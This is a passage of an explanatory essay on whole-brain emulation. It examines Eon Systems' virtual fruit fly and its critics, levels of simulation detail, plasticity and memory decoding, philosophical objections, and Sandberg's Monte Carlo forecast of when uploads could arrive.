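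The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, defines an emulation in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* as a system that reproduces "all relevant behaviors" of another system by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. Under this definition, the builder's goal determines which behaviours are relevant. A model good enough for testing a drug might fail as an upload, because the behaviours relevant to an upload include thoughts, memories and feelings that nobody can see from outside.

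For a fly, the foundation wants to know whether the copy has the same internal compass as a living fly, whether it moves between states in the same way, and whether it carries one individual's memories or synaptic strengths. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the compass as a physical ring of neurons in which activity travels round as the fly turns, keeping track of its rotation. The compass makes a good test because a program can walk to a banana without such a ring. Finding the moving activity inside a model therefore gives evidence about its internal workings that a video of the walk can't. To test for individual memories, an experimenter could train one fly to avoid an odour before scanning it, then check that its copy avoids the odour and that copies of untrained flies don't.

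### What Eon built

Eon took its brain model from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. This is the Berkeley model that responded to simulated sugar, and Philip Shiu has since become Eon's head of engineering. Every neuron in it obeys the same equation. Between spikes, the voltage *v* across the cell's membrane changes according to

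d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*,

where *V* is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds, and *g* is the push from incoming signals, which fades within a few milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts the neuron spikes and returns to rest. Each spike then adds 0.275 millivolts to *g* in a downstream neuron for every synapse between the two, or subtracts it if the first neuron is inhibitory. The 0.275 is the only number the researchers tuned. They took the rest from the connectome, from software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier work on flies.

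The body, which has 87 joints and a shape based on an X-ray scan of a real fly, came from another published project, NeuroMechFly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the brain model and the body are connected. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model computes its response, and a few of its output neurons steer the body for 15 milliseconds. Then the cycle repeats.

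A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Eon used only a handful, including DNa01 and DNa02, which control turning, and oDN1, which sets forward speed. Their signals go to controllers that programmers had already trained to walk by imitating real flies. The brain model thus supplies something like "left" or "faster", and the controllers move the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron's firing should affect the movement. They compare the arrangement to a car, whose path you can predict from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

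The model's largest omission is learning. It has no rule for changing its synapses, and Andregg accepted that the fly cannot form long-term memories. It also largely omits hunger, arousal and hormones, even though a hungry fly responds to sugar very differently from a full one. A separate model supplies activity for the visual system, which Eon describes as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on the fly's behavior. Without input, every neuron in the 2024 model is silent, which would be a serious problem under the Carboncopies test because that test compares internal activity when the fly is idle as well as when it is busy.

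The 2024 model includes 127,400 of the brain's 139,255 neurons (91%), just enough to meet the "whole brain" threshold. It doesn't meet the same group's minimum for an emulation, which Shiu helped write, because that minimum requires plasticity and the model has none.

### What the 91% and 95% measured

Andregg said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". According to Eon's launch text, as quoted by Human Progress, the 2024 brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Neither figure measures how the virtual fly behaves.

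In the 2024 paper, Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% agreed. The model, which had no body at the time, predicted such things as which neurons respond to sugar or water and which ones the fly needs to stick out its proboscis, the tube it feeds through.

The 95% figure most likely comes from the largest experiment in that paper, which used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, to see whether the flies extended the proboscis.

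| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis stayed in |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. The other published figures fit this reading. If 150 of the 164 predictions were correct (91%), removing this experiment leaves 49 correct out of 58, or 84%, the accuracy the paper reports for the other predictions.

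A score of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87%. The better evidence for the model is that ten of the eleven types it picked worked, when eleven random picks would have found one or two. It missed four of the fourteen that worked.

As a control, Shiu and colleagues then shuffled the connection strengths at random and simulated the taste of sugar again. A strong signal reached the main feeding motor neuron in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled wiring. The wiring therefore holds information about how a fly feeds, though this result doesn't show that it holds everything else about the fly.

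Eon published no comparable score for the fly with a body. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, complained about this in the Verge article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). He wanted the virtual fly's behaviour compared with real data on clearly defined measures, and added that the virtual fly does not fly.

### The critics and Eon's replies

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the survey of neuroscientists on memory, argued that you could replace the whole connectome with a short script: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. The video would look much the same, because walking and grooming are already built into the controllers. The brain model might be producing realistic activity, but nobody could tell that from the demonstration.

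He objected to the word "upload", not to the engineering, and thought fly researchers would have accepted a modest description of the work as the first closed loop joining these brain and body models. He takes "upload" to mean that the fly itself continues in the computer, so it should be able to do whatever the original could, even in situations its builders never planned for. By that standard, a rough model of a fly is not a partial upload, just as a rough sketch of a photograph is not a partial upload of the photograph.

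The Carboncopies Foundation suggested that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour once a body with its own balance and gait had smoothed it. It also criticised the virtual world for presenting one stimulus at a time, first dust, then a trail to follow, then food. With only one sensible thing to do at each moment, a model that chooses between options looks the same as one in which each stimulus triggers its own response.

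The model includes rough versions of neurotransmitters and connection strengths, although Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that it lacked both. It uses predicted transmitters to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits others, and synapse counts to set the strength of each connection. Critics can fairly object that nobody measured the transmitters or the strengths directly.

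Andregg stood by his claim when the magazine put the criticisms to him, but conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica". He called it a minimum viable product, the startup term for a first version that barely works. He said that he did not regard uploading as "a binary concept" because it has different levels, and that people would want a much higher one for themselves.

Zeleznikow-Johnston answered that on this view the bodiless model of 2024 was already a partial upload, and so was any model built with some real wiring. That seems right for now, because without a way to specify how faithful an upload is, almost any simulated fly can count as one at some level. Levels would be a good idea if each came with a test written beforehand, and Eon Systems promised to draft a framework for specifying the faithfulness of an emulation or upload.

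The company's engineers were more cautious than its chief executive. In a technical post, they warned against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of its behaviour. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu as saying that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

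### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, which describes a deliberately absurd animal. Its body is a virtual fruit fly, and its brain is a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons.

The researchers kept the worm's wiring fixed and added two artificial neural networks. One fed the fly body's sensations into the worm's neurons, and the other turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. They trained both networks by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, giving higher scores the more closely the body's movements matched those of a real fly. After training, the sphinx walked like a fly.

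The walk came from the training, not from a faithful copy of a brain, since no fly has a worm's brain. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for a learning program to map onto leg movements. The preprint suggests that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

A video of a model walking convincingly can be weak evidence that it is a true emulation, because a model with the wrong brain but a well-trained body may walk convincingly too. Suppose, for illustration, that a true emulation would do so 95 times out of 100 and the model with the wrong brain 90 times out of 100. Seeing a model walk would then multiply the odds that it is a true emulation by 95/90, or about 1.06, so a viewer who started at 10% should move to 10.5%. Shiu's shuffling experiment gives far stronger evidence on a much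 narrower question, whether the pattern of connection strengths matters for the feeding response. Real wiring succeeded 100 times as often as shuffled wiring, which would take someone from 10% to 92% on that question.

The sphinx also has weaknesses. One reviewer of the preprint pointed out that it lacked the obvious controls of shuffling the worm's wiring or swapping in a random network. Other reviewers noted that worm crawling and fly walking both depend on rhythmic activity, so the worm's brain might have contributed a useful rhythm. Walking could be an unusually easy case, and a worm's network might do much worse at steering by sight. The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join its fly's parts, but Eon's own post describes hand-chosen links to controllers trained by imitation. Eon's fly needs a control too. Srinivas Turaga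 of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network attached to Eon's fly body might also walk, and that nobody could check because the company had not published the details.

Later demonstrations had the same problem. In September 2026 researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons (Gil, 2026, *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*), and within days people had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the source code he could find. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track, could not play others and made little use of its vision. In other projects, the skill came from a flexible program trained on top of the connectome. He concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to run the full loop from sensation to movement was still a research problem.

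### A mouse within two years

Eon's next target is a mouse, by about March 2028. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston's group put the chance of a mouse emulation by 2045 at 10%. Eon and the neuroscientists may be forecasting different events, so their forecasts don't necessarily conflict. The Verge describes Eon's goal as a full digital emulation of a mouse's brain, while Gizmodo describes it as simulating the mouse's entire connectome. To be an upload in the sense that Andregg's fly was, the mouse would need only simple neurons and a virtual body that can already run, and it would not have to learn.

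Even that would be extremely hard in two years. For its fly, Eon could start from a finished connectome, but nearly all of the mouse brain was still unmapped in 2025. The company would have to map the rest far faster than anyone has so far, or guess at the wiring, as the Fudan group did. Guessing would make the date achievable, but the result would be a generic emulation at best.

A planner who intends to start preparing for human uploads once a mouse has been emulated should write down now what would count as a mouse emulation. Otherwise, a press release in 2028 could set off the preparations too early, or a dispute over the definition could delay them long after a real success. A usable trigger might require that the emulated mouse learn a new maze, that its neural activity match living-mouse recordings that were not used to build the emulation, and that the same body fail the maze when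 given a shuffled brain.

### How much of the disagreement is about words

There are already at least three dates for the upload of a fly. By Andregg's standard, it happened in March 2026. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. Hayworth estimates many years, possibly decades, for a fly whose 100,000-odd neurons all behave as they would in the living animal. A shared definition would remove most of the gap between Andregg's date and Hayworth's, but probably not the gap between Hayworth's and the summary's, because both of those require the internal activity to be right and differ on how long that will take.

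The same can happen with people. Suppose two forecasters both expect a running model of a human brain's wiring in 2050, and an upload that keeps somebody's memories in 2110. If a journalist asks when mind uploading will arrive, one may answer 2050 and the other 2110. Asking them both about the same event would remove the 60-year gap. But forecasters who agree on the event can still be unsure of its date. All the neuroscientists in the survey were given the same description of a mouse emulation, and their answers still left 50 years between the 10% date and the 90% date.

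A vague definition also gives people a reason to refuse a bet that is unrelated to Knightian uncertainty. Someone may have a good estimate of what brain models will be able to do in 2075 but not trust whoever decides whether the bet pays. A clearer contract would satisfy that person, but not someone whose doubt is about the brain, who might refuse even more firmly. "The relatives are convinced" depends mostly on how well software can imitate people, which anyone can watch improving, while "the internal dynamics match" depends on how much of the brain's detail a copy has to include, which neuroscientists do not yet know.

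## What is not yet known about what must be copied

Neuroscientists do not agree on which parts of a brain a working copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list several things that might matter besides neurons and synapses, including glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons), hormones, direct electrical links between neurons, and the way signalling molecules spread through tissue. They call the choice among these a strictly empirical question. Some of the experiments could be done in a single laboratory, but others would cost billions of dollars. It is also hard to say what experiment would show whether an emulation feels anything.

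### Eleven levels of detail

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom sorted possible brain models into eleven levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala had introduced at their Oxford workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds finer detail. For most levels they estimated how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to run a human brain, and when such a computer would first cost $1 million. The earlier year in each row below assumes that computing gets ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, a rate based on supercomputers. The later year assumes 6.4 years, the rate for ordinary computers.

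| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high-level information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | | |
| 2 | brain regions and the links between them | no estimate | | |
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | the spikes of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
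| 5 | ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | where in the cell those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |
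| 11 | quantum interactions | no estimate | | |

The effect of a change of level on the hardware date is easy to work out:

delay = (powers of ten added) × (years for prices to fall tenfold).

Simulating chemical concentrations (level 6) instead of spiking neurons (level 4) increases the computing required by seven powers of ten, a delay of about 26 years on the faster price trend and 45 on the slower one. Simulating single molecules adds eighteen more powers of ten, and another 67 or 115 years.

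The individual rows aren't very reliable. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 updates a second, which seems to multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than the 10¹⁸ they printed. The 2019 date has also passed, and the computer on which the Fudan group ran its simplified brain in 2024 cost far more than $1 million and was still much too slow. The gaps between the levels are more reliable. Even with the corrected figure, level 6 needs a million times as much computing as level 4.

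Most people at the workshop thought that something between levels 4 and 6 would do. Two hoped for a simpler model, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, even if mature emulations could mostly run at level 4 or 5. The first builders will not know what they can safely leave out, so they may have to include too much. That matters for forecasting, because forecasts are usually about the first emulation and not the cheapest. (Sandberg's later simulation of arrival dates deals with the uncertainty by drawing the level at random.)

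The level of detail required also determines what a scan has to record, so cheaper computing would not remove the problem. A team that scanned a brain for its wiring and later found that it needed protein concentrations might have to start again with another brain. That would not be possible when uploading a particular person, who has only one.

### Is any level enough?

All of this assumes that copying the brain at some level above the quantum one is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. It holds that, at some scale, the smaller, faster events below affect the larger, slower ones only through a few summary quantities, so a model can replace the small events with those quantities. For example, a program that emulates an old computer copies its bits and ignores the electric currents in its chips, because small variations in a current do not flip a bit. Turbulent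 water lacks this separation, so nobody can predict its larger movements in detail without simulating the smallest ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether very small disturbances in the brain affect behaviour. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron has influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into different behaviour. But brains are full of random noise, and people still remember things like their own names. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so no model will match a brain spike for spike for long. They suggest requiring only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then behave in a way the original might have.

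That seems right over short periods, but systematic errors don't average out the way noise tends to. Random 1% variations in a synapse's strength from moment to moment may make no difference. But if a model makes every synapse of some type 1% too strong, after a year it could be in a state the original brain would never have reached.

If no scale separation exists, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible. A simulation of every particle in the brain would presumably still behave correctly, but even simulating individual molecules would take 10²⁵ times as much computing as simulating spiking neurons, and no one has a way to scan a brain that finely.

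Researchers could soon start to answer this question by modeling one small, well-understood piece of tissue, such as a retina, at several levels of detail and finding the coarsest model that still does what the tissue does. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" version for worms, young zebrafish and flies, in which researchers collect recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same animal and use them to find out which details matter.

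A success will be more informative than a failure, though. If a coarse model of a fly circuit works, its level of detail is enough for that circuit and that behaviour. A failure could mean that the level is too coarse or that the builders put in the wrong numbers, and they can always try again at the next finer level, so no single failure can show that every level will fail. The Berkeley fly model already gives some evidence that level 4, or something even simpler, is enough for a feeding reflex, but deciding whether to forgive a brother is far more complex. Nobody is likely to know which level human brains require before there are emulations of mice, and perhaps of larger mammals.

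### The rules by which a brain changes

A neuron responds to a signal within thousandths of a second, but plasticity is slower. A busy synapse may become temporarily stronger or weaker over a few seconds, while lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and synapses grow and disappear over days or weeks. Biologists understand the fast processes much better than the slow ones.

A model with fixed connections, such as Eon's fly, leaves out the slow processes and so cannot learn. This hardly matters over a few seconds, or perhaps minutes, because most synapses in the living brain would barely change in that time either.

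To make the model learn, its builders need rules for how a neuron of a given type and state changes after receiving a given pattern of signals. Researchers have equations that reproduce how synapses respond to standard laboratory stimulation, but they don't know whether those equations hold for the irregular neural activity of an animal's daily life.

No instrument can watch the synapses of a whole circuit in a living brain for a week and then map them, which would be the obvious way to find out what must be copied. Electron and expansion microscopes can resolve every synapse but need dead tissue, so they give one picture per brain. Light microscopes can image the same patch of living brain day after day, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, and they blur details much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. A researcher can therefore map the synapses of a mouse that has learned a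 maze, but cannot make the same map of that mouse before it learned. Electrical recordings only partly fill the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed activity are often compatible with many different settings of a model.

Another way is to grow neurons in dishes. Technicians would raise them from stem cells for one to three months, give each culture a set pattern of signals, chemically fix the culture after a set time and examine its molecules. Fixing kills the cells, so each culture yields only one measurement. A rough estimate is $30 to $100 per measurement, plus the cost of incubators and microscopes. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

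Nobody knows which of those totals is closer to what emulation requires. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules depend on 1,000 types of neuron, 10 chemical environments, 10 patterns of input and 10 lengths of time. Testing every combination once would take a million measurements. If the rules also depend on how recently the animal slept and on which cells are nearby, with ten possibilities for each, the number rises to a hundred million. A good theory could greatly reduce that number, just as physicists can predict how a gas behaves without measuring every combination of pressure and temperature. But no such theory exists yet for synapses.

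A three-month-old neuron that was grown in a dish and has never been part of an animal may not change in the same way as one that has spent forty years in a person's brain. Simulating a synapse molecule by molecule would avoid growing cells, but it would currently cost roughly a thousand times as much per measurement, or more, and researchers would still have to check the simulation against real tissue.

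An emulation with small errors in its rules might still be coherent. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories in people who can still walk and hold a conversation. An upload with slightly wrong rules might similarly seem like the right person throughout an afternoon of tests, then become less like that person over the following months.

With enough money, a large project could probably learn the rules for cells in a dish within some years. It is less clear when anyone will know that those rules work in a whole brain, because showing this requires an emulated animal that keeps learning as a real one would. This research would have to be paid for only once if people turn out to share nearly the same rules, but part of the cost would recur with every upload if the rules vary with a person's genes and history.

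### Reading a memory from a dead brain

An upload made by slicing depends on information that remains in the brain after all activity has stopped. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that long-term memories survive this. Worms and slices of rabbit brain have kept signs of memory through preservation at very low temperatures. Some avalanche survivors whose hearts had stopped from cold kept their memories and personalities after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memories probably depend on continuing activity and would be lost.

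McKenzie and colleagues also point to the speed of recall. A person can recall an old memory in less than a second, using brain regions that may be centimetres apart, and they think only electrical signals travelling through the connectome are fast enough for this. They expect that a preserved brain must keep the connectome and certain molecules on it, such as ion channels and receptors. If some of those molecules are missing, someone scanning the brain might be able to infer them from others that usually occur alongside them.

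Memories are very probably stored somewhere in the brain's structure, but they could still be in a part that scanners miss. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) provisionally held that the things that must be preserved for uploading to be possible include the pattern of connections and the sizes of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. The foundation has an obvious interest in a positive answer, yet it conceded that the evidence for this view was "nowhere near sufficient". It also cited a possible exception, a 2014 experiment by Fredrik Johansson and colleagues in which single cells in the cerebellum learned how long to wait before responding, apparently by a mechanism inside the cell. A map of connections might not show that mechanism. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that neuroscientists remain split over where the brain stores memories.

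Aspirational Neuroscience, a group founded by Kenneth Hayworth, is trying to settle the matter with a $100,000 prize for the first team to decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. Inferring an old head injury from a scar would be trivial. Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *The Memory Decoding Challenge* (2025), gives two examples that would clearly count. Each male zebra finch develops his own song, and a team could win by working out a dead bird's song from his brain. A team could also win by examining a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and identifying the route the rat had learned through a maze. A full emulation that reproduced an animal's learned behaviour would also win, but the organisers designed the challenge so that teams don't need to build one.

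A blind test would be easy to arrange. Give a team the connectomes of ten finches and recordings of their ten songs in random order, and ask which song belongs to which bird. The chance of getting all ten right by guessing is one in 3.6 million. (This is easier than writing out a song from the map alone, so the judges might want more.)

The group also gives awards of $25,000 for progress. One went to a study that found a linear relationship between a synapse's size and its strength, so a microscope image could supply some of the numbers a model needs. Another went to a study in mice that found stronger connections between neurons involved in the same fear memory. The Carboncopies Foundation's newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), reported four more awards in November 2025. Nobody had won the $100,000, though the organisers hoped someone would within a few years.

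At the same event, a panel of specialists discussed what a winner would have to do, and the podcast Brain Inspired published the recording. Large obstacles included proofreading and the lack of an agreed definition of a memory, let alone a non-trivial one. The panel also discussed whether a team must find the circuit in the wiring that the animal itself uses to read the memory. In response, the organisers began writing example studies that could qualify.

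Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks either result would be informative. A win would show that a preserved brain holds at least some memories in readable form. If long, determined efforts failed, that would suggest that memories depend on activity that a dead brain no longer has. A win would be much stronger evidence, because failure to decode a finch's song by 2035 might mean either that the song isn't in the map or that nobody had proofread enough finch brains. Even a win would leave open whether the method works for a memory of a wedding, because nobody can play back the original memory to check the decoded one against it.

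In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, published in *Science* in August 2026, Kazumasa Tanaka, Yu-Ju Lin and their colleagues put mice into artificial hibernation. Neurons in the hippocampus became much less active and lost many of their spines and synapses, yet the mice kept their memory. Retention depended on how the synapses were arranged in space, not on the strength of individual ones, according to *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a release from WPI-IIIS, one of the institutes involved. Tanaka told Live Science, in *Memory may not work how we thought*, that the study concerns how the brain keeps memories and does not contradict the standard view that it forms them by strengthening synapses. He also said that the physical traces of a memory drift within days.

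This is mostly encouraging for uploading. If a mouse can lose many synapses and still remember, a scan that misses some synapses may not ruin a memory, and a static map can show a spatial arrangement. The finding is less encouraging for reading memories from synapse size alone. The study covered one region of the mouse brain, in the early period before other regions take over a memory for long-term storage.

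Of the unknowns about uploads, this one has the clearest criterion for success. A small success, in a finch or a fly, could come soon. Getting evidence that a preserved human brain holds most of a lifetime's memories would take a far larger project, and might not be possible until an upload can be asked about them.

### Mandelbaum's case against the connectome

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a team with a complete human connectome would still lack much of what makes up a mind, even if it could read memories from the connectome. His main example is neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which are not part of a wiring diagram. They can change how a neuron fires and switch whole circuits on or off. In the worm, they act on every neuron and synapse. A drug can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome.

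Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. The processes that make up a mind may take place below the level of neurons, so that builders would have to copy far more than the wiring. Or conscious experience may depend on the brain's biological material, and a computer copy would not have it.

The need to copy more than wiring is a weak objection to Sandberg and Bostrom. Their level 5 includes the modulation of each part of a cell, their level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters, and most participants in their workshop expected emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6. By their table, including the chemistry would require another 25 to 45 years of hardware progress, which would delay emulation considerably but not rule it out.

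Mandelbaum thinks builders will have to know more as they model the brain in finer detail. Sandberg and Bostrom expect finer models to need more data and computing but less understanding, since physicists know how molecules move and nobody knows what most brain regions compute. I think both views can be partly right about the middle levels. A synapse is simpler than a cortex, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still omit neuromodulation and that measuring neuromodulators across a brain is even harder than recording spikes. Researchers could test models of neuromodulation in small animals. If a simulated fly's neuromodulators are set to match a hungry fly's, it should respond to sugar as a hungry fly does, and it should lose interest when they are set to match a full fly's.

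Whether a copy would have experiences depends on what consciousness is. Mandelbaum compares three theories. In higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious if its owner has a thought about it. In global workspace theory, it is conscious if it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. A computer could meet both conditions. The biological theory, which he takes from the philosopher Ned Block, ties consciousness to the particular electrical and chemical machinery in brains.

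Block supports it with an experiment from 1960. People briefly see three rows of four letters. If asked for one row just after the letters vanish, they can report three or four letters from whichever row it is, so they seem to have seen almost all twelve. If asked for all the letters, they can still report only three or four. Block concludes that people experience more than they can report, so experiencing something cannot be the same as having it available to report. A defender of the workspace theory can answer that the other letters were in a brief unconscious store and became conscious only when the request drew attention to them. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out Block's theory, not that it is right.

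He then argues that uploads without feelings might be useless as workers. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might want nothing and sit idle. On some theories it would also have no beliefs, because a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action.

This seems to me the weakest part of his case. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour. If a chain of physical events in the original brain makes a hand reach for a cup, the matching chain in a good emulation produces the same movement, whether or not anyone feels thirsty. A model that leaves out dopamine might well sit idle, but its builders would notice the flaw. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation good enough to fill a human job does not appear to depend on strong assumptions about the nature of mind. The employer from the LessWrong thread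 could get a satisfactory worker, though Mandelbaum could still deny that the worker wanted anything.

The best-known reply on consciousness comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The patient's behaviour never changes, and they keep saying that they feel fine. If the final, all-chip brain has no experience, either experience vanished when the surgeons replaced a single neuron, or it faded gradually while the patient sincerely insisted that nothing was happening. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the right organisation is enough for experience. A supporter of the biological theory can accept that experience fades, and say that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own minds.

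No experiment currently in prospect would settle whether an emulation is conscious. A faithful emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because the original would have said so. Scientists may or may not ever develop a theory of consciousness good enough to decide the question. People who bet on uploads can avoid it by writing a contract about memory and behaviour, but someone considering an upload as a way to survive death can't.

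### Aaronson's freebits

Scott Aaronson raises a doubt based on physics. The no-cloning theorem, a basic result of quantum mechanics, rules out any way to make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If some of what a person does depends on such states, a scanner could not copy everything relevant.

Ordinary quantum randomness would not be a serious obstacle. If a neuron's firing depended on the decay of a radioactive atom, physicists could calculate the odds, and an emulation could use a random-number generator with the same odds. The emulation would then do things the original might have done, with the same probabilities, even if it didn't do exactly what the original did.

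In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson considers the possibility that some quantum states have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that nobody could know even the probabilities of what they will do. He calls these states freebits. Light left over from the Big Bang might carry them. A freebit would then have to reach a brain and influence something tiny, such as whether an ion channel opens, and the brain would have to amplify the difference enough to change the person's choice. Aaronson thinks this speculation is worth taking seriously, but does not claim that it is true.

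The claim that brains amplify molecular events that have no probabilities would fail if everything below the level of neurons affects them only as noise with known odds. A machine that gave accurate probabilities for a person's choices would also refute it. Confirming the claim would be harder, because when a predictor fails, either the probabilities don't exist or its builders haven't found them. Neuroscientists could learn fairly soon how far small nervous systems amplify molecular events, but there may never be a decisive test of whether some of those events have no probabilities.

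Aaronson and the LessWrong commenter both use the term Knightian uncertainty, but for different things. Aaronson applies it to what a particular brain will do next. On his account, this uncertainty comes from freebits in the physical world, so more research would not remove it. The commenter applied it to the date when uploads will arrive, and much of that uncertainty comes from things that people could find out, such as the level of detail that must be copied and the rules of plasticity. Somebody could be sure of the date of the first upload and still think that nobody can give odds on what it will do.

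## Sandberg's simulation of arrival dates

Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail an emulation needs, so in 2014 Sandberg estimated arrival dates by trying many possible answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks a random value for each unknown, calculates the arrival year those values imply, and repeats the process with new values. The share of runs that produce an emulation by a given year is the model's probability of emulation by that year. The often-cited date of 2064 comes from these results.

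The model sets four conditions. A powerful enough computer must exist, some project must be able to pay for it, a scanner must be able to record at least one whole human brain finely enough, and neuroscientists must know how to turn the scan into a running model. The model doesn't depend on which technology meets each condition.

### Six random draws

The program first draws the level of detail, using the roadmap's scale. Sandberg centred this draw around level 5 (ion channels and voltages), the middle of the range favoured at the Oxford workshop, and gave it a variance of one level. The level fixes how much computing an emulation needs:

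*C* = (number of parts to simulate) × (operations per second for each part).

On the roadmap's figures, one extra level can multiply *C* by a thousand.

The program next picks the budget for the computer, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion. It draws the logarithm of *B* uniformly, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion, and the median is about $32 million. The limits are the same in every year, although a richer world could presumably spend more.

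The third draw is a whole future for computing, *M*(*t*), the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*. Sandberg started from historical data on computer prices. For each run the program picks data points at random until it has as many as the original set, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and fits an S-shaped curve to them. Computing power per dollar rises quickly along this curve and then levels off. The hardware is ready in the first year when

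*M*(*t*) × *B* ≥ *C*.

The data barely constrain where the curve will level off, because it hasn't yet. For 2100, the middle 90% of the curves run from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS (million instructions per second) per dollar, a spread of 37 powers of ten. The upper end is physically absurd, since Sandberg cites a limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter, and a dollar would have to buy some 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. These extreme curves barely affect the arrival dates, because hardware a trillion times better than necessary is never the bottleneck, but they distort the estimates of how many emulations could run at once.

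The remaining draws concern research. Sometime within 30 years of 2014, scanning moves from small exploratory projects to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. The scanner is then ready after a random delay with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Sandberg chose a decade because he regards scanning as engineering, comparable to the Human Genome Project. About one in six of these delays comes out negative, and the program drops the minus sign, which raises the average delay to nearly 12 years.

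Working out how to interpret the scan starts in the same year, but its delay has a standard deviation of 30 years. He found this part the hardest to estimate because it depends on funding, luck, skill, and how well the chosen methods suit a brain that nobody understands yet.

The three dates are therefore

hardware date = first year when *M*(*t*) × *B* ≥ *C*,

scanning date = research start + scanning delay,

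neuroscience date = research start + neuroscience delay,

and the emulation arrives at the latest of the three. Requiring several things at once pushes the answer back a long way. If three independent technologies each had an even chance of being ready by 2050, all three would be ready by then only one time in eight. Scanning and neuroscience are not independent in this model, because a late start delays both.

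Some simplifications make the dates too late, and others make them too early. The model requires an emulation to run at normal speed. A project that accepted 1/120th of that speed, as the Fudan group did with its simplified brain, could start some 8 to 13 years sooner under the roadmap's two price trends. On the other hand, the budget covers only the computer, so a working scanner counts as ready even if nobody can afford it.

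### One run, worked through

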